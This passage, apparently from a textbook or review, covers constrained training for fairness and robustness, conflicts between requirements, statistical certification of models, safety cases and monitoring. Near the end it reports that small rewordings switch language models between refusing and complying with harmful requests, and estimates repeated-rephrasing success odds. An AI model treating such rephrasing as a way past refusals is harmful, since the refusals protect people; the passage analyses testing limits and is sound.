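Chamon and colleagues used the same data but required instead that the share of people predicted to reoffend in each racial group be at most one percentage point above the overall share. Without the constraint, a logistic model predicted reoffending for 52.2 per cent of African-Americans and 24.1 per cent of white people. With it, the share for white people rose to 39.8 per cent, and the share for African-Americans was 1.5 points above the overall share. That exceeds the limit by half a point, which is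 well within sampling error because they tested on only a fifth of the data. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

The logistic model met this limit by using race. Being African-American raised the predicted odds of reoffending by almost 30 per cent in the unconstrained model but lowered them by 40 per cent in the constrained one. Changing someone's race would therefore change some predictions, so the constrained model would probably fail the constraints that Chamon and Ribeiro had imposed. Each experiment succeeded, but a developer who wanted both kinds of fairness would need a third model that satisfies both, and such a model may not exist.

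For robustness, Chamon and Ribeiro trained a network on FMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and limited its loss on images altered by a PGD attack. Changes are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.04 is about 10/255.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 0% at 0.04 |
| Constraint on attacks of size 0.04 | 88% | 85% at 0.04, 9% at 0.08 |
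| Constraint on attacks of random size, 0.07 on average | 87% | 67% at 0.12 |

The network that met its constraint at 0.04 was almost useless against changes twice as large. Varying the size of the attacks during training solved most of this problem and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only about one more point. As in RobustBench, the accuracies measured under attack are upper limits.

In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, Chamon and colleagues found that constrained training gave a better compromise between ordinary and robust accuracy than adversarial training, but needed two to five times as many passes through the data. The penalty weight rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, which a single fixed weight could not have reproduced.

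### Getting one model that meets the limits

*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) shows the alternation seen with the eight borrowers in a real two-layer network trained on COMPAS. The constraints limited how much the network's predictions could change when gender or race was changed. After accuracy had settled, at least one constraint was violated in 85 per cent of the rounds shown, so an engineer who stopped at an arbitrary round would probably have had a model that violated a constraint.

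The violations were small, however, and Elenter and colleagues explain why. Over all functions, not just those a given network can represent, the problem is convex for common losses and has a single best solution that meets every constraint. If the network can approximate any such function to within $\nu$, its constraint values at the best penalty weights differ from the ideal ones by an amount of order $\sqrt{\nu}$, so approximating four times as well halves the possible violation. In their experiment, a richer model cut the violations by up to a factor of ten.

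This suggests using a large network, but a larger hypothesis class also needs more data before results on the sample carry over to new cases. The theorem of Elenter and colleagues covers only the optimisation and assumes that the true averages are known. A bank with few records that chose a larger network could therefore reduce the violations that come from the optimisation but increase those that come from limited data.

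*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) changes the penalty instead of the network. It uses the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is a multiple of the squared excess over the limit, so a model gains nothing by staying far below the limit. With the eight borrowers and a multiple of 9, the total is 0.25 for the 20 per cent cut-off, 0.375 for the 10, 30 and 40 per cent cut-offs, and 0.625 for the 50 per cent cut-off. Training now picks the right rule, the 20 per cent cut-off, which it could not do with any ordinary penalty weight.

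Boero and colleagues prove that their method's final model approaches the best feasible one without random mixing, and that the remaining error disappears as the sample grows. On COMPAS, 1.5 per cent of their final model's predictions changed with gender, compared with 7.6 per cent for the ordinary method's final model. Their model was also slightly more accurate.

The proof requires a smooth loss and a smooth network, which rules out ReLU units. It also requires conditions on how the loss curves around the best solution, and nobody can check these in advance. Finally, training must get ever closer to the lowest possible penalised loss, which gradient descent does not guarantee for a neural network. The method is therefore a better way to search for a model that meets the limits, but the bank still has to measure the finished model on new data.

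### Does a model that meets every requirement exist?

An algorithm can meet several requirements together only if the hypothesis class contains a model that meets them all. Suppose the bank sets two limits for its eight borrowers. The worst-case error rate must be at most 25 per cent when debt shares may be off by five points, and the error rate in group B must be at most 25 per cent. Only the 20 per cent cut-off meets the robustness limit, and only the 50 per cent cut-off meets the fairness limit, so no cut-off meets both.

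Here the conflict comes from the hypothesis class. If the bank may use a cut-off of 20 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, it misclassifies only borrower 3, and no debt share is within five points of its group's cut-off. This rule meets both limits easily, but it has to use the applicant's group. Other conflicts, such as the one among fairness criteria when groups repay at different rates, remain however large the class is.

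The penalty weights can help reveal a conflict between requirements. Chamon and colleagues prove that if some model meets every limit on the sample by a margin $\xi$, the best penalty weights add up to at most $B/\xi$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. With $B=1$ and a margin of one percentage point, this bound is 100. If the total weight settles above 100, no model in the class meets every limit on the sample by a full percentage point.

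This test is reliable only if training finds the true minimum in every round. With a neural network, weights that keep growing may mean that no suitable model exists, or that gradient descent has not found one. A temporary rise does not show that no suitable model exists. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the weight passed 200 and then fell almost to zero.

### Conflicts between requirements

The conflict between robustness and accuracy is the easiest to see in the figures. On FMNIST, the constraint at 0.04 lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.5 points. But the most robust CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench is only about one point less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one. Because these are different networks, the comparison does not prove that robustness can be had without losing accuracy, but it shows that a large loss is not inevitable at these sizes of change. Proving robustness still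 requires giving up much more accuracy.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews conflicts between fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification. In one of the best understood, differentially private training tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups. The main cause is the clipping step in DP-SGD, because records that the model fits badly have the largest gradients, and clipping shrinks those the most.

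Suppose group B supplies 5 per cent of the bank's records and has gradients four times as long as group A's. Measured by total gradient length, B has about 17 per cent of the influence on the model. Clipping B's gradients to the length of A's reduces that share to 5 per cent, so the model's poor fit for B is corrected more slowly than in ordinary training.

A fairness constraint could counteract this, but the bank cannot add privacy to the same list of constraints, because their losses depend only on the finished model. The bank would have to make the whole training algorithm private, including the updates of the penalty weights, which also use the records. Fairness methods can also weaken privacy when training is not private. Cresswell describes how giving a small group more influence makes a model memorise that group's records more strongly, which helps attackers identify who was in the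 data.

Improving either robustness or equal treatment can worsen the other. According to the studies Cresswell reviews, adversarial training widens the differences in accuracy between classes, partly because some classes are harder to learn than others. Fairness methods can move the decision boundary closer to the training examples, so a smaller change to an input is enough to alter the prediction. Robustness can also weaken privacy. One study tested six common defences against adversarial examples, and all six made it easier to work out who was in the training data.

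Cresswell concludes that improving one or two properties in isolation is not enough, and that researchers should study them all together. The review mentions helpful interactions but deliberately looks for harmful ones, so it does not show how often conflicts occur or how large they are after careful tuning. The 13 compatible constraints on COMPAS show that requirements need not conflict.

The practical advice is still sound. If a bank's model passes a robustness test and the bank then retrains it for fairness, the test result no longer applies to the model in use. The bank has to measure every property on the final model.

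### Can causal models reduce the conflicts?

In *Position*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue that these conflicts have a common source. Each requirement is that a model's behaviour stay the same when something changes: the group for fairness, one training record for privacy, and the conditions for robustness. But a model can improve its accuracy on the existing data by using anything that predicts the outcome, including things that these changes affect.

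One proposal is to use a causal model, which describes how each variable influences the others, to decide which links a predictor may use. In medicine, gender can affect the risk of a disease through biology and affect a recorded diagnosis through biased treatment. A requirement that predictions never depend on gender would remove both links. With a causal model, an engineer can block only the second, which loses less accuracy.

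This idea can improve the constraints. Chamon and Ribeiro's tests change a person's gender or race and keep every other feature the same, so they detect only a direct effect. If higher interest rates had pushed some people in group B into debt, a test that changed the group in a record from B to A but kept the debt would miss that effect. A causal model would show that the debt should change too, and by how much. But the bank would still have to decide whether it may count that debt against the applicant.

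Binkyte and colleagues go further and argue that causal reasoning is necessary once several requirements must hold together. The COMPAS experiment is evidence against the strong form of this claim, because it met 13 constraints with little loss of accuracy and no causal model. Causal knowledge may be necessary to choose the right constraints, but an algorithm can impose them without it.

Binkyte and colleagues base their claim that causal models can resolve the conflicts on a reinterpretation of earlier studies and a simulation in which causal knowledge improved fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability without reducing accuracy. The simulation is a favourable case because whoever builds synthetic data knows how each variable affects the others. A bank lacks that knowledge, and Binkyte and colleagues accept that observational data alone is generally not enough to separate stable links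 from misleading ones. Invariant risk minimisation is designed to learn the stable links from data, but on average it did no better than plain ERM in DomainBed.

Part of the proposed solution is also to measure accuracy differently. A model that ignores an unstable link may be less accurate on today's applicants but more accurate after conditions change. Binkyte and colleagues recommend judging the model by its accuracy under such changes. This is reasonable for a bank preparing for a recession, but it doesn't recover any accuracy lost on today's applicants.

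Some conflicts do not come from misleading links. If two groups truly repay at different rates, fairness criteria conflict whatever caused the difference. Differential privacy requires enough noise to hide any one record, even when the model uses only stable causes. Binkyte and colleagues cite evidence that causal models lose less accuracy under private training, which would reduce the conflict between privacy and accuracy but not remove it.

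## What can testing the finished model guarantee, and how many samples does it take?

The bank can test its final model on new applicants, however it trained the model. Like conformal prediction, such a test supports a guarantee that requires assumptions about how the bank picks the test cases, but none about the model. A few hundred cases are enough to check a modest limit on the error rate, but a test for very rare failures can need more cases than anyone could collect.

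### What makes a test valid

Nessler and colleagues argue that optimisation alone gives no guarantee that a model will do what people expect in a particular application. A network with millions of weights can work on three or four inputs and fail on another that lies between them. They want every certificate to rest on three things:

- a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it
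- minimum performance requirements that come from an analysis of the risks
- a statistical test of those requirements on random cases that had no influence on the model

Their claim about optimisation is slightly too strong. Private training guarantees privacy without any test, and a compression bound can put a limit on a network's average error without held-out data. But they are right in practice about accuracy, because a held-out test gives a far tighter limit for a deep network than any bound computed without one.

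In their risk analysis, Nessler and colleagues also treat the probability of a failure as a target, whereas ordinary engineering usually treats it as a fact to estimate. If the bank can afford defaults by at most 12 per cent of the people it approves, that figure becomes a requirement, and the test has to confirm that the model meets it.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit catalogue in which the certification company TÜV Austria applies this approach. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms co-wrote the paper, so the catalogue puts their view into practice but does not independently support it.

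The catalogue requires a provider to describe how cases arise in practice, the technical conditions for recording them, and how to draw a sample. One example is a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, where 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent are red. In a simple random sample, an accuracy of 80 per cent could mean that the system is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one. In a sample with equal numbers of each colour, the same accuracy would mean that it is right about at least 60 per cent of the red parts. Both samples are legitimate, but readers need to know which one the tester used to interpret the figure.

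The definition is written in words, so two careful readers may understand it differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product-liability law and ask how an average informed user would understand the definition. This is a sensible way to settle disputes, but the mathematical guarantee then applies to a distribution that nobody has written down exactly.

Testing is more expensive for the bank, because it learns whether people repay only by lending to them. To test its model on all applicants, it would have to lend to a random sample of them, whatever their scores. In the earlier example, half of all applicants are heavily indebted, and 70 per cent of those default. A test on 15,000 applicants would include about 7,500 loans that the bank would normally refuse, and about 5,250 of those borrowers would default. The bank could make the test smaller, but if it left these applicants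 out, it would not learn whether the model is right to refuse them.

### Faults that auditors find

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical faults from several years of audits, without saying how common each one is. Some providers had defined the domain badly, for example by training and testing a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when they intended it for use across Europe. Others had imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters, so neither the training data nor the test data included the real conditions.

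Other faults were in the test itself. Some test sets were too small to support a confident conclusion. Some developers reported accuracy without separating the kinds of error, or skipped the statistical test. Others found a pattern in the model's failures but ignored it because the overall score looked good enough.

Leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the training process, is harder to notice because it makes the results look better. A developer may put frames from one video into both the training set and the test set, or use the whole dataset to choose features before splitting it. In 2017, researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They split the data by image, so the same patients appeared in both sets, and the network could recognise patients instead of the disease. When the researchers later split the data by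 patient, performance fell.

Engineers can also leak information without copying any data, by designing the model with the test cases in mind. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed test sets for certification. They argue that once a pass is worth money, nobody can rule out that some knowledge of the test set has influenced training. Fixed public benchmarks are still useful for comparing training methods, but certification requires random cases that the developers have not seen.

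### How many cases does a test need?

By Hoeffding's inequality, limiting a failure rate to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 15{,}000$$

random cases. If the bank measures an error rate of 11 per cent on that many applicants, it can state with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at most 12 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

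Hoeffding's inequality holds for every failure rate, including rates near one half, where chance variation is largest. When failures are less common, a calculation based on the binomial distribution needs fewer cases. For a model with an error rate of about 5 per cent, roughly 1,300 cases give the same one-point margin.

Often the bank only needs to know whether the model meets a limit. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a model that must be more than 90 per cent accurate and gets 94 per cent of its test cases right. With 100 cases, this result is not enough evidence that the model meets the limit, because a model that was exactly 90 per cent accurate would do at least as well 11.7 per cent of the time. With 200 cases, it would do so only 3.2 per cent of the time, so the model passes at the usual 5 per cent level.

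A small test can also reject a good model. A model with a true accuracy of 94 per cent would fail the test with 200 cases more than four times in ten. The test would need about 400 cases for that model to pass nine times in ten. A provider with a good model therefore has its own reason to pay for a larger test.

For rare failures, the best possible result is a test with no failures at all. A model with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent cases without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

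$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Test needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| One in 100 cases | 299 cases |
| One in 1,000 cases | About 3,000 cases |
| One in a million cases | About 3 million cases |
| One in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

One failure during the test raises the number of cases needed by more than half, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

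The last row is aviation's limit for critical functions such as flight control, which *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) uses as its model for AI. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete the test. For software, aviation authorities require developers to follow a strict, traceable process and check the program systematically against its requirements, instead of relying on such a test to establish the figure. A neural network has no readable program to check in this way.

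### Testing every group

Setting a requirement for every group multiplies the number of cases needed, because each group must be tested on its own cases. If a group makes up 1 per cent of applicants, the bank would have to draw about 1.5 million applicants at random to get 15,000 from that group. The bank can instead seek out members of small groups and adjust the overall figures to account for this, which Nessler and colleagues accept if the adjustment is mathematically justified. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and testing each to within one percentage point would take about 15 million cases even if every combination were equally easy to find.

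Running many tests also makes a wrong pass more likely. If a model is exactly at the limit in 20 groups and the bank tests each at the 5 per cent level, at least one group passes wrongly 64 per cent of the time, assuming independent tests. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend correcting for this, for example by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests. The bank needs such a correction if it publishes a list of the groups that passed. With 1,024 groups and Hoeffding's inequality, each test needs about 3.3 times as many samples after this correction.

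If the bank instead approves the model only when *every* group passes, the bank needs no correction for testing many groups. A model that breaks the limit in some group is approved only if that group wrongly passes, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. But a good model may then fail. If it has a 90 per cent chance of passing in each of 20 groups, it passes all of them only about 12 per cent of the time.

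### What driverless cars show about rare failures

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, US road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

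In reality, there will be some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20 per cent. This takes about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even further because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

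Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the simplest test for injuries takes only around 4 million miles without one. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show the cars were safe on either measure before they went on sale.

From 2009 to 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, which Kalra and Paddock consider too few to compare their injuries and deaths with those of human drivers. Suppose a company's driverless taxis had covered 270 million miles. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about 208 reported injuries over that distance. If the taxis had only 40, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The company would still have to show that the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads and conditions.

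For deaths, 270 million miles is about the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated if none occur, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. A record of 270 million miles would therefore support a strong claim about injuries but not, by itself, one about deaths. In practice, a company could drive that far only with cars already in public use, so the record would not contradict the conclusion that test drives before release are too few.

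An average over millions of miles can also hide a consistent failure in an unusual situation. Suppose the cars often fail to recognise that construction work has closed a freeway. A test designed around the application domain should include closures, since they are part of freeway driving, but they may be too rare to affect the overall crash rate much.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about a car except its mileage. Developers have some evidence of safety before the first drive, and the useful question is how much the driving adds. Suppose engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and a 10 per cent chance that it is ten times the human rate. After 30 million miles without a death, they should be 99.6 per cent sure that the lower rate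 is correct. If they had started at 50 per cent, they would be 96 per cent sure.

This needs far fewer than 275 million miles, but only because the engineers have already ruled out every rate between those two. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

### Certification with a fixed failure rate

Levy and Perl propose setting the requirements and testing the system in separate stages. In the first stage, a public authority decides how often the system may fail and which input variations it must handle. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which reflects a judgement about how many accidents society will tolerate. In the second stage, statistical tools estimate the failure rate, and the system passes only if the upper bound of the estimate is no higher than the permitted rate.

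The first stage would solve a problem that the EU's AI Act leaves open, because a provider could no longer choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results. No major jurisdiction has set such failure rates for AI. The second stage relies on a tool called RoMA, which works as follows for a single input:

1. RoMA makes many random changes to the input, within the permitted size.
2. It runs the network on each altered copy and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer.
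3. It checks whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution. If they do not, it tries to transform them so that they do.
4. It uses the fitted normal curve to calculate the probability that a random change would push the confidence in a wrong answer above a chosen level.

An outside tester can use RoMA without the network's weights, provided the network outputs its confidence in every answer. An extension, gRoMA, applies RoMA to a random sample of inputs from one category, such as photographs of pedestrians, and averages the results.

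Levy and Perl report comparing RoMA with an exact method that divides the input space into regions and calculates the true failure probability. On the small ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact values. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and timed out after a day on slightly larger problems.

RoMA's main advantage is that fitting a normal curve lets it estimate very small probabilities from few samples. If the chosen confidence level is six standard deviations above the average, a normal curve puts the probability of exceeding it at about $10^{-9}$. RoMA can produce this figure from a thousand samples, whereas counting failures would take 3 billion. Its main weakness is that the estimate depends on the normal curve being right far beyond the data, because a thousand samples contain almost no information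 about events much rarer than one in a thousand. Suppose one change in 10,000 exposes a narrow flaw in the network. A sample of 1,000 changes misses the flaw 90 per cent of the time, and RoMA's estimate could then be 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that an unsafe system can be certified because sampling missed a flaw like this.

Even after the transformation, the assumption that confidence values are normally distributed often failed when researchers added random typing errors to language models' inputs. RoMA's robustness estimates were still close, at 94.44 and 93.94 per cent against true values of 94.61 and 93.84 per cent. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small when the failure rate is around 5 per cent, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of $10^{-9}$.

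If the normality check fails, Levy and Perl suggest either testing every possible input, which is rarely feasible, or narrowing the permitted changes until the values become normal. The resulting certificate is valid, but only for the narrower set of changes. Users will still make typing errors that the certificate excludes, so the excluded changes need to be stated as prominently as the certified ones.

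gRoMA has further limits. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for the sampling of inputs, and Levy and Perl suggest that a developer could use the same inequality to calculate how many samples would certify a rate of $10^{-9}$ with 99 per cent confidence. The answer is about $2.3\times10^{18}$, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second. With a practical number of images, gRoMA can support a limit of around 1 per cent. It also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in 20 under normal conditions could still get a good score.

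Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system for cars that must cope with glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. They describe how to divide the permitted risk among the three, but give no measured failure rates. Their limit is per hour of driving, while gRoMA estimates failures per altered image, and an hour of video contains many thousands of images. Fixing a limit in advance is sound, but the example does not show that anyone can verify one as strict as aviation's.

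### The draft standard for statistical tests

ISO/IEC 24029-3 would be the first part of its series to cover statistical tests of a network's robustness. ISO lists it as a draft under development, and the Serbian standards institute (ISS), in *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, gives 28 April 2026 as the close of voting.

The draft text from ISO (2025) requires organisations to describe the intended domain and the relevant disturbances, and to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it. It calls for tests of single disturbances and of meaningful combinations. It recommends, but does not require, using statistical methods to check the effect of moving a network to different hardware, because a change in rounding can change the network's answers. The draft acknowledges that these methods can explore far more inputs than a proof can but cannot rule out a failure they did not find.

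Its pass rule is weaker than the tests described above. A network counts as robust if its *measured* failure rate is below the threshold, with no margin for chance. Suppose the threshold and the true failure rate are both 10 per cent. With 100 test cases, the measured rate falls below the threshold about 45 per cent of the time. Requiring the upper confidence limit to be below the threshold would reduce this to at most 5 per cent.

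### Testing again after an update

If the bank retrains its model, it needs a new test, and repeating tests makes a wrong pass more likely. Suppose every new version is exactly at the limit, so each has a 5 per cent chance of passing wrongly. If the bank tests 14 such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is more than half.

Schweighofer and colleagues recommend two procedures that keep the total chance of any wrong pass at 5 per cent. In one, fixed-sequence testing, the bank tests each update at the full 5 per cent level as long as every earlier version has passed. After the first failure, no later version can pass, even if the company fixes the fault.

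The fallback procedure divides the 5 per cent among the updates in advance. The bank might reserve 2.5 per cent for the first version and 1.25 per cent for each of the next two. If the first version passes, its share carries over, so the bank tests the second at 3.75 per cent. If it fails, its share is lost and the bank tests the second at 1.25 per cent. Later versions can still pass after a failure, but they need stronger evidence. If the bank instead halves the share each time, then under Hoeffding's inequality a tenth version that follows a failure needs a little over three times as many cases as a single test.

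These procedures correct for the number of tests, but they don't correct for leakage. If engineers study the failures in one test and retrain the model to fix them, those cases have influenced the new version, so the bank has to draw new ones for the next test. A model that keeps learning in use is harder to assess because it can change after every test. Nessler and colleagues think a small number of controlled updates between assessments could be acceptable, but that nobody can test in advance how a freely self-optimising system will develop.

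### Passing a test by mixing bad models

Some requirements also let a provider pass without improving any of its models. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that sees only a system's results in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. The regulator charges providers a fee to enter the market and grants licences whose value depends on those results. Ideally, every provider that meets the requirement can expect a profit, and every other provider a loss.

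Singh and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, such a scheme exists exactly when every random mixture of failing systems also fails. A minimum average accuracy has this property, because mixing two models that fall below the minimum gives an average that is also below it. A minimum accuracy for the worst group does not. If the regulator requires at least 65 per cent accuracy in each of two equally large groups, two models can each fall short in a different group while a random mixture of them meets the requirement in both.

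| System | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Average | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% | No |
| Model 2 | 50% | 90% | 70% | No |
| A coin toss between them for each applicant | 70% | 70% | 70% | Yes |

The expected value of a licence for the coin-toss system is halfway between its values for the two failing models. If the licence is profitable for the coin-toss system, it must be profitable for at least one of those models. If it is unprofitable for both, it is also unprofitable for the coin-toss system, and so for an honest provider whose single model is 70 per cent accurate in each group, because that model's results look the same as the coin-toss system's. A checklist of several requirements usually has the same weakness, since one model may fail on accuracy and another on robustness while a mixture of the two passes both.

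Worst-group accuracy can still be measured. A large enough test in each group would correctly show that the coin-toss system is 70 per cent accurate in both. Some fairness methods produce such mixtures on purpose. Whether the provider has cheated depends on whether the regulator objects to letting a coin toss affect an applicant's result. If it does, the rule has to prohibit this explicitly, and the regulator will need more than accuracy figures to enforce it.

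Singh and colleagues suggest replacing worst-group accuracy with a weighted average over groups, or rejecting every system whose results could have come from a mixture of failing models. With equal weights, however, all three systems in the table score 70 per cent, so the average cannot distinguish a model that performs evenly across groups from one that performs very unevenly. The stricter rule would reject the honest provider.

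A regulator can still choose a workable rule for a particular problem. In an experiment on the Waterbirds photographs, Singh and colleagues prohibited any mixture of random guessing and a plain ERM model that relied on the background. The entry fee was 15 units, and a licence could be worth at most 250. The group DRO model's licence reached the maximum value, while the plain ERM model could not earn back the fee.

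### Why random tests miss hostile inputs

A random test estimates how often a model fails on cases that arise by chance, but an attacker looks for any case in which it fails, however rare. Nessler and colleagues point out that adversarial examples usually do not come from the distribution of the application domain, so a sample from that domain provides little information about them.

For the linear classifier with 10,001 features from the section on robustness, changing each feature by 0.1 in a random direction typically moves the score by only about 0.5, because the changes mostly cancel out. The average score is 29 points away from the decision boundary. The classifier is still wrong less than once in ten million cases, so a random test with a million cases would almost certainly find no errors. If an attacker chooses the direction of every change, changes of the same size move the score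 by 50 and the classifier is wrong more than 99.99 per cent of the time, which a larger random test would not reveal.

RoMA has the same limit because it changes inputs at random, and Levy and Perl make no claim about malicious inputs. To measure resistance to attack, the ISO draft instead uses search methods such as PGD. These find many failures that random sampling misses but, unlike a proof, can miss some.

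The problem is greatest for chatbots, because their users choose the inputs. Nessler and colleagues think testers can measure how a chatbot responds to typical first questions and check that it does not produce unethical content nobody asked for. But a user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question and try again, which makes even a well-meaning user an attacker in the technical sense. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. If each rewording had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past a refusal, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

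## How are proofs, tests and monitoring combined into a case for a whole system?

Most models work inside a larger system, and its other parts can catch some of their errors. If a car's model misses a pedestrian in one video frame, the next frame, a radar or the driver may still detect the pedestrian. Yet evaluators nearly always assess only the model, as Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) complain in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge the whole system with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

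### A safety case for a braking camera

A safety case consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a driver-assistance camera takes 20 frames a second, and its model misses a pedestrian in one of every thousand frames. The manufacturer might claim that on city streets, at up to 50 km/h, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path less than once per million hours of driving. The argument splits this claim into smaller ones, each with its own kind of evidence.

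| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car has to brake for a pedestrian about once in 100 hours | Records from a fleet of cars |
| The model misses a pedestrian in at most one frame in 1,000 | Held-out test on random frames from city streets |
| The tracking and braking software does what its specification says | Proof, or conventional software testing |
| With tracking, a second camera and a radar, the system misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 | A calculation from the failure rates of the parts |
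| Outside these conditions, the system warns the driver and switches itself off | Test of the monitor |

If all five claims hold, the car fails at most once in a million hours (100 × 10,000), as the manufacturer claimed. The first, second and last claims are statistical. With 95 per cent confidence in each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15 per cent, unless the manufacturer corrects for the number of tests.

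### When redundancy works

The fourth claim is the weak point. To avoid false alarms, the software brakes only if the model detects a pedestrian in at least three of five consecutive frames. It fails to brake if the model misses the pedestrian in three or more. If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of this is about $10 \times 0.001^3$, or one in 100 million. A second camera with its own model can also trigger the brakes. The fallback is a radar that triggers the brakes without any learned component, though it misses one pedestrian in 20.

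Misses in neighbouring frames are unlikely to be independent, because the frames are almost identical. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000, perhaps someone in dark clothes at night, is invisible to the model in every frame, and these people account for half of all missed frames. The model still misses one frame in 1,000 on average. The second camera's model, trained on the same data, misses four in five of these people.

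| System | Pedestrians missed, independent errors | Pedestrians missed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, one frame | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| With tracking | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| With a second camera | 1 in $10^{16}$ | 1 in 2,500 |
| With the radar | 1 in $2\times10^{17}$ | 1 in 50,000 |

With the blind spot, tracking halves the failure rate instead of dividing it by 100,000, and the second camera adds very little. The radar still divides the failure rate by 20 because it fails for different reasons. But if the radar also misses half of the people in the blind spot, perhaps because they are standing next to parked cars, the system misses one pedestrian in 5,000. The car then fails once in 500,000 hours, so the manufacturer's claim is false.

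Multiplying failure rates appeals to engineers because each part can be tested on relatively few cases. If the radar detects about 60 pedestrians without a miss, that is enough to show that it misses at most one in 20. Showing directly that the whole system misses at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss, by the formula from the previous section. Engineers can learn more from fewer cases by staging difficult ones on a test track, but they can only stage cases they have thought of.

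A fatal crash in 2018 involved both tracking and a fallback. An experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin (2024) recounts in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the car's sensors had detected her, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting during the last five seconds, which would be a hundred frames at 20 frames a second. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking system from Volvo, the car's manufacturer, in favour of its own, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

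### What monitoring can guarantee

Conditions can change after the last test, so a safety case also needs evidence from the system in use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that aviation has mandatory incident reporting and that regulators track the side effects of medicines after approval, while similar arrangements for AI are just starting to appear.

One kind of monitor detects unfamiliar inputs by scoring how unusual each new frame is. The ranking method from conformal prediction can set the threshold so that, on average, at most 1 per cent of familiar frames trigger an alarm. At 20 frames a second, that could still mean a false alarm every five seconds, so a practical monitor has to be stricter or combine many frames.

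This guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor detects a harmful change. A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect posterior drift, such as the drift caused by the bank's relief scheme, because the application forms look the same as before.

Another kind of monitor tracks the error rate itself, which requires knowing the right answers. Suppose the bank wants an alarm when more than 12 per cent of approved borrowers default, and a recession raises the rate to 20 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the bank needs about 230 loans with known outcomes before a measured rate of 20 per cent shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is above 12. By then it has made those loans and many more whose outcomes it does not yet know.

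If the bank repeats this test every week, false alarms accumulate. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that avoids this by calculating a lower limit on the error rate that remains valid however often someone checks it. The method needs less labelling because it combines a small set of true labels with artificial ones. Such monitors show that risk has passed a threshold, but not why. Banerjee and Raju's own system is meant to trace the risk to the data, the hardware or the model. They prove results about false alarms and detection delays, each under stated assumptions, and acknowledge that behaviour alone may not be enough to separate the three sources.

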